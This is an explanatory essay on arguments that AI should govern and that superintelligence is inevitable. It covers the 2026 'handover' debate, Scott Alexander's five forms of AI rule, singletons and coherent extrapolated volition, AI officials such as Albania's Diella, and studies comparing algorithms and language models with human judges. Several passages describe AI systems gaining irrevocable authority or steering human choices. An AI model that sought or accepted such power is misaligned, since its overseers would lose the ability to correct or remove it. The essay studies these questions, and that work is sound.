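# Arguments that AI should govern, and that superintelligence is inevitable

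## What is being claimed

Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to make better decisions than humans, and that we should therefore let it make the most important ones, including those of government. A separate argument is that people will build AI far more capable than any human whatever anyone does to prevent it, or that trying to prevent it would do more harm than going ahead. Both kinds of argument have supporters inside the companies that build AI, some of whom dislike the future they predict.

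### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including running institutions such as companies and ministries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion, usually meaning a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has. Journalists often blur the two, as in The Independent's 2023 report *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. The difference matters because people have much less reason to put an AI in charge of all civil servants if it only matches a good one.

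*Alignment* is how closely an AI's aims and conduct match the intentions of its makers or of the people it affects. An AI that carries out its company's wishes may be badly aligned with the public, so anyone who proposes that "an aligned AI" should govern has to say whose intentions count.

*Machine rule* is an arrangement in which an AI's decisions on public matters are final, rather than advice to a human who decides. For example, an AI that drafts a national budget is an adviser if the finance minister can reject the draft, but it rules, at least in that matter, if the budget takes effect whatever the minister thinks. Some cases fall in between, such as when ministers formally keep a veto but no longer dare to use it, or no longer understand enough to use it.

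Machine rule is also different from automation. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew this distinction in November 2026. He separated an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Some decisions fit both descriptions. In a New York Times interview that February, Amodei had argued for turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An AI that decided which patient got the last intensive-care bed would be completing a task and exercising power over people. Whether that is machine rule depends on whether anyone could overrule the AI.

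In a *handover*, humans deliberately give AI ultimate control over society. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes the hopeful version, in which people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has sketched five forms a handover could take, the most complete of which he calls "God". Critics use *handoverism* to mean favouring or accepting a handover. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, the first part of a series on the subject, that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from *successionism*, the view that AI should take humanity's place even at the cost of human interests. A handoverist in Alexander's sense puts human interests first and thinks that machines might serve them better.

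### Four claims

The word "handoverism" covers both approving of AI rule and expecting it. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, whose post of 16 November 2026 Parekh reproduces, applied it to people who believe that humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand control of the world to AI. Combining the two attitudes makes it hard to interpret estimates of how many people hold the view. Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the researchers and writers who work on AI safety outside the companies lean this way. In Parekh's account, these people hold "some version" of the view, and the versions range from welcoming a benevolent machine ruler to resignation. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, gives the same figure as the share that *supports* handover. The figure is one writer's estimate, made a few weeks after moving to San Francisco, and it does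 not measure how many of these people would choose machine rule if they thought they had a choice.

It helps to pull four claims apart.

**AI should govern.** This is a value judgement that machine rule would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. Alexander accepts it conditionally. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine this.

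**AI will end up governing.** This is a prediction, and people who make it may dread the outcome. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls it "the silent consensus" of the AI industry. He first used the phrase in a Harvard lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball rejects both the prediction and the outcome, but grants that events could prove him wrong.

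The prediction also has a conditional form. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, knows of no workable plan for living with superintelligence that avoids both a handover and something as bad. He concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence.

**Superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does.** On this view, no choice that companies or states might realistically make would prevent it. This is a stronger claim than a forecast. Someone may expect companies to build superintelligence within five years because no government will intervene, and still believe that a government could stop them. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, describes the belief in inevitability as widespread and argues that it is false.

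**Trying to halt superintelligence would be worse than building it.** A halt is an enforced stop to the development of superintelligence, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. This differs from one company closing its laboratory, and Alexander's position depends on the difference. He opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy under which worried employees would leave the AI companies and warn the public. But he supports a pause that binds everyone, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges while attacking him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

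Calling superintelligence inevitable is in some tension with calling a halt dangerous. If nothing could halt the work, only failed attempts to halt it could do harm. People who make both claims usually use "inevitable" loosely, to mean that a halt is conceivable but would require too great a sacrifice. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders warned that stopping would require something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail.

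The table gives one holder for each claim, along with something that the same person rejects.

| Claim | A holder | What the holder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI should govern | Scott Alexander, provided the AI is aligned | That a halt would be worse than building: he supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz notes |
| AI will end up governing | Mowshowitz, if people build superintelligence and avoid something worse | That machine rule is a good solution, and that people have no option but to build |
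| Superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does | An AI company employee whom Teslo quotes | That AI should govern: "It's not my preferred outcome" |
| Trying to halt it would be worse than building it | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in their 2023 statement | That AI should govern: Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports |

Few people hold exactly one of these views. The employee in the third row, for instance, also expects AI to rule. But a person could think superintelligence is unstoppable and still expect humans to keep final authority over it, as a state commands an army far stronger than its ministers. Whether that comparison still holds when the army is also cleverer than the ministers is disputed, but that is a separate question from whether anybody can stop superintelligence from being built.

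### How the claims prop one another up

In conversation, people tend to argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, that something so capable will end up running things, and that the sensible course is therefore to make sure it is kind and manage the handover of power well. Teslo's informant made most of this argument in one sentence, saying that "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point", he could see no other option for where humanity would go. He added that rule by a benevolent AI was still much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die".

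In that reasoning, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable rules out the option of not building it. Handing over control then only has to be better than extinction, so even someone who would never have chosen machine rule over human government finds it the best option left. The argument may be sound if superintelligence really is inevitable, but otherwise it shows only that rule by a benevolent AI is better than extinction, which few would deny and which is not a reason to want AI rule.

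Some also argue that superintelligence is inevitable because it is desirable, and so people will build it. In the statement that The Independent quotes, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever listed reasons why superintelligence would be hard to stop, the first being that "the upsides are so tremendous". Borretti thinks that the beliefs in inevitability and desirability protect each other from doubt. Someone who believes that superintelligence is unavoidable, and that it will bring vast benefits if it goes well, will keep looking for a narrow path to those benefits and hardly consider that there may be no such path and that people ought to stop. Borretti offers no survey evidence for this. Teslo's informant partly fits the description, since he too has stopped looking for a way out, but he sees no such benefits.

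Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. An executive who is sure that it is near and unavoidable has a reason to build it first, and so brings it nearer. Alexander's fallback, which he calls "plan C", follows this logic by having the careful companies go as fast as they can and use their lead for safety. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for winning the race. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is harsher, describing inevitability as a story told by technology "prophets" who also claim that only they can keep humanity safe from their creations. Such self-interest is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

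Teslo has heard a more modest claim from people in the industry. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, she says some of them want an outside force to stop them but feel they cannot stop on their own. "We cannot stop" then means that no company can stop alone. That may well be true, and it doesn't rule out a government or a treaty stopping all of them.

It is therefore possible to reject any one step of the argument without rejecting the others, and someone in the debate has rejected each one. Ball does not assume an outcome will be good just because his industry thinks it is certain. Altman and Brockman want to keep building but deny that AI must take charge. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also ask for limits on how far its abilities may exceed people's. Mowshowitz accepts that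 superintelligence would probably leave humans no good way to stay in charge, but he draws the opposite conclusion from the informant's, that people should not build it. Alexander can consistently want both a handover and a pause, since anyone who would give power only to an AI of proven good character has a reason to want time to prove it.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence, so a strong result on one barely affects the others. The argument that AI should govern requires evidence about how well machines decide and an account of what gives anyone the right to rule. The history of technologies that states banned or abandoned is relevant to whether superintelligence is inevitable, but hardly relevant to who has the right to rule. The case against a halt depends on estimates of two risks that no one can measure directly.

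### From Butler to the quarrel of 2026

The prediction that machines will overtake humans is older than the computer. In an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were improving faster than humans and would one day hold supremacy over them. Butler urged readers to destroy the machines first, and wrote that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was far more cheerful about the same prospect in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will take its place.

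In 2023 OpenAI, which was itself building AI, made the argument that stopping development would be risky as well as difficult. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, as Mills (2026) points out in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

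The public dispute began in October 2026, when Alexander published a defence of handover and Ball gave the Harvard lecture against it. On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it "absurd" to say he wanted to surrender human free will. Five days later OpenAI called for limits on AI capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these would require safeguards before each step up in capability. On 5 December Williams expressed disbelief at Amodei's denial.

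These arguments appeared when they did largely because of what AI could do by then. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, and that within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to Anthropic's account in The Straits Times, Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's own code in September, so each model speeds up work on the next. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if the trends continue, but that they might not.

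## What it would mean for an AI to govern

People who use AI agents already let them make some decisions. Mowshowitz made this point in reply to Mills's report on Anthropic, citing the coding session running on his own computer. For an AI to govern therefore has to mean more than people delegating decisions to it.

### Four questions and a ladder

Four questions help to tell the two apart. The first is how wide the AI's scope is, which could range from parking fines to a country's whole budget. The second is whether a human must approve each decision before it takes effect. The third is revocability, meaning whether humans can in practice take the power back. The fourth is who sets the aims. An AI that applies a tax statute pursues aims that a legislature chose, while one that decides how much tax to raise and what to spend it on chooses aims for everybody.

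Approval and revocability together form a ladder. The table shows it for an imaginary town that uses AI to handle building permits.

| Rung | What happens to an application | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI recommends and an official decides | The decision |
| Default with a veto | The AI's decision takes effect after ten days unless an official stops it | The power to stop a decision in time |
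| Delegation under review | The AI grants or refuses the permit at once, and the applicant can appeal to an official | The power to correct a decision afterwards |
| Final authority | Nobody can overturn the AI's decision, but the council can end the whole arrangement | The power to dismiss the AI |
| Irrevocable authority | Nobody can overturn the decision or end the arrangement | Whatever the AI allows |

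Machine rule means that an AI has final authority, however narrow the scope. A town that gave an AI irrevocable power over garden sheds would have machine rule. A national government that consulted an AI on everything it did would not, as long as it took only advice. Few people would mind the town's arrangement, and those who argue about handing power to AI have much wider powers in mind.

Some states already delegate some decisions to computers, subject to review. Since 2017, German law has let authorities issue fully automated decisions, but only where a statute permits it and the law leaves officials no discretion. A computer can therefore calculate a tax bill, which the taxpayer can object to, but it can't decide whether a family deserves an exception.

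An arrangement can be higher on the ladder in practice than on paper. In a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an official who approves every recommendation without reading it is not really deciding.

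A much more capable adviser could also gain power by choosing what to recommend. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan by six forecasters and researchers, describes what might happen if one company built superintelligence first and managed to align it. A handful of people, or perhaps one person, would control the AIs for some months. The AIs would present them with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A human would still make the choice, so the AIs would formally be advisers, even though they had selected the options.

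### Alexander's five forms

Alexander's essay in defence of handover, "Against Against Handover", describes five versions of AI in power. Parekh places them on a slider that starts from today's human control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The four questions don't order them as neatly, because some of these AIs would have a narrow scope but hold power that nobody could take back.

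**Kemalist AI** is named after the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, founder of the Turkish republic. The comparison is presumably with the Turkish army. According to the Middle East Institute's *The New Civil Military Relations in Turkey* (2022), Kemalist factions in the armed forces held strictly to Atatürk's principles, including republicanism and secularism, and saw themselves as guardians of the state and its people. They left daily politics to politicians and stepped in when they judged things had gone badly wrong, as in the coups of 1960 and 1980.

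An AI built on that model would let people elect governments and pass laws, and would intervene only to protect certain founding principles. Humans would set its aims in advance. Its scope would usually look small, but it would have final authority in a crisis. It would presumably also decide what counts as a crisis, which would make its scope hard to limit.

The Turkish precedent is not encouraging. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes a "co-dependency" in which politicians could be irresponsible because voters expected the army to step in, while each coup confirmed the army as guardian. Carnegie judges that this hindered the development of a mature democracy. The army eventually lost its political influence after the AKP, a party with Islamist roots, won the 2002 election, and a coup attempt in 2016 failed. But an army depends on soldiers who can refuse orders and on a public that can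 turn against it. Whether an AI guardian would have similar weaknesses depends on how people built it.

**President Claude** is, in Parekh's summary, an aligned AI that wins an election. It is the most familiar arrangement of the five. A president has wide scope and makes some decisions that nobody can reverse, such as granting a pardon, but serves a fixed term and faces courts and a legislature. If those limits continued to work, this would be a fairly mild form of machine rule, in which President Claude had final authority over some matters but voters could remove it.

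Unlike a human president, an elected Claude would be trained by a company, Anthropic, and a later version could have somewhat different values from the one voters chose. The country would have to decide whether Anthropic may update the president. Allowing updates would give the company power over the government that voters never gave it, but forbidding them would mean that nobody could correct a fault in the president's values before the next election.

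**Parliament of Angels** gives every person an AI representative that votes as that person would after studying the issue for thousands of hours. Parekh classifies this as government by "billions" because the people remain the principals, those on whose behalf the AIs act. Each citizen does supply the aims for their own representative, but it is less clear who has final authority over decisions.

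Suppose that a woman opposes a new power station near her village, but her AI representative votes for it because it predicts she would change her mind after reading everything there is to read. If she can cancel the vote, the AI's choice is only a default. But if she cancels its votes often, predicting what she would think after thousands of hours of study achieves little. If she cannot cancel the vote, the AI has final authority over it, justified only by a prediction of what she would want if she were better informed. She cannot easily check that prediction, because she would have to do the reading herself.

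**Night Watchman** takes its name from the "night-watchman state", a term the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle used to mock the liberals of the 1860s for wanting a state that did nothing except protect people and their property. The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a minimal state in 1974. An AI version would presumably enforce a few prohibitions and leave everything else to people. In the discussion under *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, a commenter on LessWrong imagined something similar, in which a single superintelligence would enforce "hard boundaries", above all against building other superintelligences, and people would have a great deal of freedom inside them.

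Because the AI's scope would be narrow, daily life for most people might change less than under President Claude. But the AI would have to be very hard to remove. Anyone who could switch it off could then build what it was meant to prevent, so its designers would have a strong reason to give it irrevocable authority. They would also have to set the limits of that authority correctly the first time. For example, a ban on building superintelligence might require the AI to inspect every large computer in the world, and people would have no one to appeal to if it began to inspect small ones too.

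**God** has no limit on its scope. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying he would tell a godlike AI, once people had established its alignment, to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She thinks he favours this form. Humans would give their approval once, at the start, and the AI would choose even the aims. A benevolent AI might return many decisions to people, but they would keep those powers only as long as the AI allowed it.

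*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), an essay against handover, cites a 2023 Anthropic slide that envisioned "utopia ruled by God in a box". The phrase shows how easily people confuse an AI that advises with one that rules. In AI safety, a box is a set of restrictions that keeps a system from acting on the outside world. An AI that people can keep in a box is only an adviser, however wise, and would have to leave the box to rule. Mowshowitz doubts that the slide received full corporate approval, so it is poor evidence of company policy.

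### One ruler, or one will

Discussions of AI rule often mention the *singleton*, a concept the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2006 essay. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. An AI could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world government or a global dictatorship, so the term does not mean the same as machine rule.

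President Claude, ruling one country among two hundred, would be machine rule without a singleton. A worldwide Night Watchman would be both machine rule and a singleton, even if it hardly ever acted. The difference affects revocability, because people under one of many rulers can sometimes emigrate or get help from abroad, while a singleton by definition leaves no place outside its control.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* is one answer to who should set the AI's aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed it in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligence. The AI would try to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky worried that a small group of programmers would otherwise write their own values, mistakes included,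 into something that nobody could later correct.

If everyone alive today would come to condemn some common practice after enough thought, an AI that followed their present wishes would protect the practice, while one that followed their extrapolated volition might end it. Both would serve people's wishes in some sense. In the Parliament of Angels, each person's improved opinion counts as one vote and a majority can win, whereas Yudkowsky's AI looks for what the improved opinions have in common.

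Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition to be temporary. He called it an "initial dynamic" that would work out what should replace it, and he discussed adding a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the result beforehand and refuse it. With such a judge, humans would approve the whole future once, then live under decisions justified by wishes they might not recognise as their own. Coherent extrapolated volition can therefore give an AI ruler aims, but it provides little guidance on what happens if the ruler has misread them.

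The plan in *AI 2040* spreads power much more widely. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity then delays superintelligence until 2040. By then, dozens of companies around the world have caught up with the leaders, all AI research is public, and the great powers have deliberately entered what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase adapts the nuclear doctrine and suggests that each side could wreck the other's computing centres if the other broke the agreement.

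In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence arrives with no singleton, and several governments can still use force against one another's machines. The machines' power could therefore in a sense be revoked, but by states and not by their citizens, and doing so would become very damaging once economies depended on the machines. Teslo nevertheless calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover anyone has offered. She and the plan's supporters can both be right. Involving many companies and countries prevents one person from using AI to rule the rest, which is the outcome the plan most aims to prevent, but it does not settle whether people or their AIs will make the decisions in each country.

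### Ministers, directors and candidates

Several governments and political campaigns have announced that an AI holds, or should hold, office. It is hard to tell from the titles how much the AI is allowed to decide.

The best-known example is Diella, which the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a minister in September 2025. The national information agency, AKSHI, developed Diella with Microsoft, and it began that January as an assistant that helped people get official documents on the government's website. Rama said that the ministries would gradually hand decisions on public tenders to Diella, and that this would rid the tenders of corruption. A week later, an avatar in traditional dress said in a video shown to parliament that it had not come to replace people, while opposition members protested.

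The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister rather than appointing the software itself, so a human politician holds the power and answers for it. Procurement law likewise makes the contracting authorities, which people run, responsible for awarding contracts. Although Diella was called a minister, it was therefore legally an assistant. When Rama announced the appointment, his government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would guard against someone manipulating the system. If officials one day lost the power to reverse Diella's awards, Albania would have machine rule over procurement, a limited field that involves a great deal of money.

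Who controls an AI system matters even when the system has only limited authority, because an incorruptible program is of limited use if the people who configure it can be bribed. Diella was built and run by the Albanian agency AKSHI. In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and a deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

Kazakhstan went further, at least formally. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns large stakes in the country's railways, oil and uranium, announced that an AI called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote. The fund had trained the system on its own internal documents and past board decisions. Unlike advice, a vote counts whether or not a human agrees with it. But SKAI has only one vote on a board that the prime minister chairs, so it would decide a matter only when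 the other members were evenly split.

The legal force of even that one vote is doubtful, because Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies reserved board seats for natural persons when the fund made the announcement. The law had also kept a program called VITAL from becoming a director of Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, in 2014. Newspapers reported that VITAL had a seat on the firm's board, but legally it was at most an observer. The partners agreed not to make any investment that VITAL had not endorsed. VITAL could therefore block a deal on its own, which gave it more influence than SKAI's one vote would, but the partners could end the agreement whenever they liked.

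The United Arab Emirates chose a more careful title. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an *advisory* member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, from January 2026. It was to analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and give technical advice. It has no vote, which puts it on the lowest rung, but its scope is unusually wide.

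The Emirates also use AI to help make law. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose system links laws to court rulings and public services, tracks the laws' effects and proposes amendments. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. Ministers still approve each bill and the president signs it. The Federal National Council reviews bills but cannot block them, so much depends on how carefully the ministers read them. If drafts arrive faster than anyone can study them, the system's proposals will start to pass by default unless someone objects.

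AI candidates come closest to asking voters outright for rule by machine, and few people have voted for them. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI shape policy. He received about 4,000 votes and came last of three candidates. The British businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would gather voters' opinions and turn them into policies for local people to approve. Endacott, who would have held the seat and voted in Parliament himself, received 179 votes.

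Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year, proposed the most complete delegation to an AI. He promised to let VIC, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, make every decision, and to do nothing but carry out its instructions. Miller would legally have been the mayor, though, and no court would have made him keep the promise, even if he had broken it on his first day. He won 327 votes in the primary and was eliminated.

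Before the vote, OpenAI shut down the chatbot, VIC, for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to build another. If he had won, OpenAI could have shut VIC down again within hours, but Cheyenne's voters would have had to wait for the next election to remove it.

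## The argument that machines would decide better

Victor Miller told reporters that he got the idea to run a chatbot for mayor after a city official wrongly refused him some public records. He thought an AI would have known the law. The general argument for government by machine is similar: humans govern badly, machines decide better or soon will, so public affairs would go better if machines made the decisions.

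This argument is about results. Whether better decisions would give a machine the right to rule is a separate question. The failures of human governments support AI rule only if an AI would do better at the same work, with the same missing information and the same people trying to deceive it.

### The case in its advocates' words

The philosopher Steven James Bartlett sets out the argument at length in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He treats the first premise as too obvious to defend: "The human record of self-governance is surely dismal." He then lists human limits that he thinks AI does not share. The cognitive ones include poor memory, trouble with complex information, and the need to teach every generation the same things again. The psychological ones include serving vested interests, letting emotion overrule reason, and what he calls "political obsession",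 the pleasure of belonging to one side and fighting the other.

Some of Bartlett's evidence is weak. He cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and asks how they could then manage a world of 196 countries. But governments don't rely on one person's short-term memory. A finance ministry has thousands of staff, along with files and computers, and its budget contains far more than any of them could recall. Bartlett also prints a table of American presidents' IQs, attributed to the "Lovenstein Institute", that ranges from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. The institute does not exist, and the figures come from a 2001 internet hoax.

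Bartlett is more persuasive about learning. When a driver dies because he didn't look for a car coming the wrong way, nearly all other drivers learn nothing from it. A network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car at once. An AI administration could likewise copy a correction to every office overnight, though it could copy a mistake just as fast. Bartlett concedes that government by AI would have faults nobody can foresee, and that people might one day learn to govern themselves well without it.

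In *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, an episode of his podcast, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026) asks whether our grandchildren will vote for a human with a party and human weaknesses, or for a system that can "simulate millions of possible futures". The podcaster Joe Rogan went further in September 2026. He hoped that people would eventually "farm off" government work to AI, including foreign policy and perhaps decisions about war, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*. Rogan knew the idea terrified people, but asked them to consider "the disastrous effects that we've had so far with humans doing it". He also called the prospect of AI taking over the world horrifying. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants more human control over AI, answered that AI is "a tool, not a governing authority".

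Rogan reasons almost entirely from the first premise. He argues that people have handled war terribly, so something else should try. But a lack of clever peace plans is not the only reason wars continue. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a sceptical philosophical paper, argues that problems such as climate change persist partly because huge numbers of self-interested parties must act together to solve them, and the solution must be morally acceptable to them all. An AI adviser might design an excellent treaty that neither army trusted the other to keep. A single AI that commanded both armies could use that power to enforce the treaty, but a much less intelligent ruler with the same power could do so too.

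*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study of language models, cites better evidence of human unreliability than Bartlett's. Research on Louisiana's juvenile courts found that judges passed longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The paper also cites the best-known study of this kind, in which Israeli parole boards granted fewer requests the longer they had gone without a break. That result is less secure. Critics pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break.

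### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before computers could give useful advice. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which a trained professional and a simple statistical formula each predicted something about a person, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would fail. The formula did at least as well as the professional in nearly all of them.

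William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2000, using 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the team analysed the data, formulas clearly beat experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly lost in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. The experts' experience made no difference to the pattern, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

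These formulas weren't intelligent, and many did little more than add up a few facts with fixed weights. Their advantage was that they gave the same fact the same weight every time, while a professional might weigh it differently from one day to the next. Meehl also described where they fail. A formula might correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema almost every Friday, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

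In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied a modern version of the method to bail. After an arrest in New York, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and state law then required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The team trained an algorithm on the records of defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of whom had faced such a decision. In simulations, using the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

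Such a study has no outcome to check when the algorithm would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, because nobody knows whether that defendant would have returned to court. The judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the file did not record, such as that the defendant was drunk or threatening.

The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient judges and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until the total share of defendants jailed matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the records showed who came back to court. The algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.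 However, this method can only test the algorithm as an addition to a lenient judge's decisions. The headline figures depend on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files.

The algorithm also could not settle the most political question, which is how many innocent people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing. It could only rank defendants by risk. Both headline figures come from the same algorithm, and choosing between them, or something in the middle, means weighing liberty against order.

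A good algorithm may help little as an adviser, because judges often ignore its advice. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required its judges to consider risk scores in 2011, and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better, on both accuracy and fairness. The majority's results are an argument for giving the algorithm the final word, but that would also block the minority's better decisions, unless a court can find out in advance which judges to trust.

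### Language models as judges

Bail algorithms predict one outcome from a short list of facts. Deciding a lawsuit requires reading arguments, finding the applicable law and applying it, all of which language models can now do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant and whether the precedent favoured conviction or acquittal. The human judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant and paid little attention to the precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, much as law students' decisions had in the same experiment.

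In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers gave GPT-5 a more routine case, a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. Nebraska law entitled a badly injured passenger to $750,000 for pain and suffering, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, a firm rule required the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard favoured whichever state was most closely connected with the dispute, which the designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

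The gap is large, but some of the judges' "errors" may not be errors. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard allows only one answer, since the legal materials mention several other considerations. They also noticed that the judges tended to err against applying the cap. Only 31 per cent applied it, when 46 per cent should have done so under the designers' reading of the law. These judges may have thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. The supreme court of Kansas struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment.

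Posner therefore doesn't conclude that machines should replace judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture that April, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He argued that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which seldom reveal judges' real reasons. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision, though his account of published opinions implies the same doubt about human judges. Someone who wants judges to apply the law as written and leave changes to the legislature will find GPT-5's record much more attractive than he does.

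The 200 runs also came from a single model, so they are more like asking one judge 200 times than polling 200 judges. *Generative Gap Filling* found that people disagree about legal questions far more than models do, even when the models come from different companies. The models' consistency is a clear gain in fairness for two people with identical cases. But disagreement among judges lets an appeals court notice that something is wrong. If every court used the same model and it misread a statute, they would all make the same mistake.

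The results vary with the model. In the accident case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 50 per cent. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Other researchers, whom Posner and Saran cite, found that some earlier models changed their answer to the same legal question in up to half of cases. GPT-5 did not change its answers, even when the researchers reworded its instructions.

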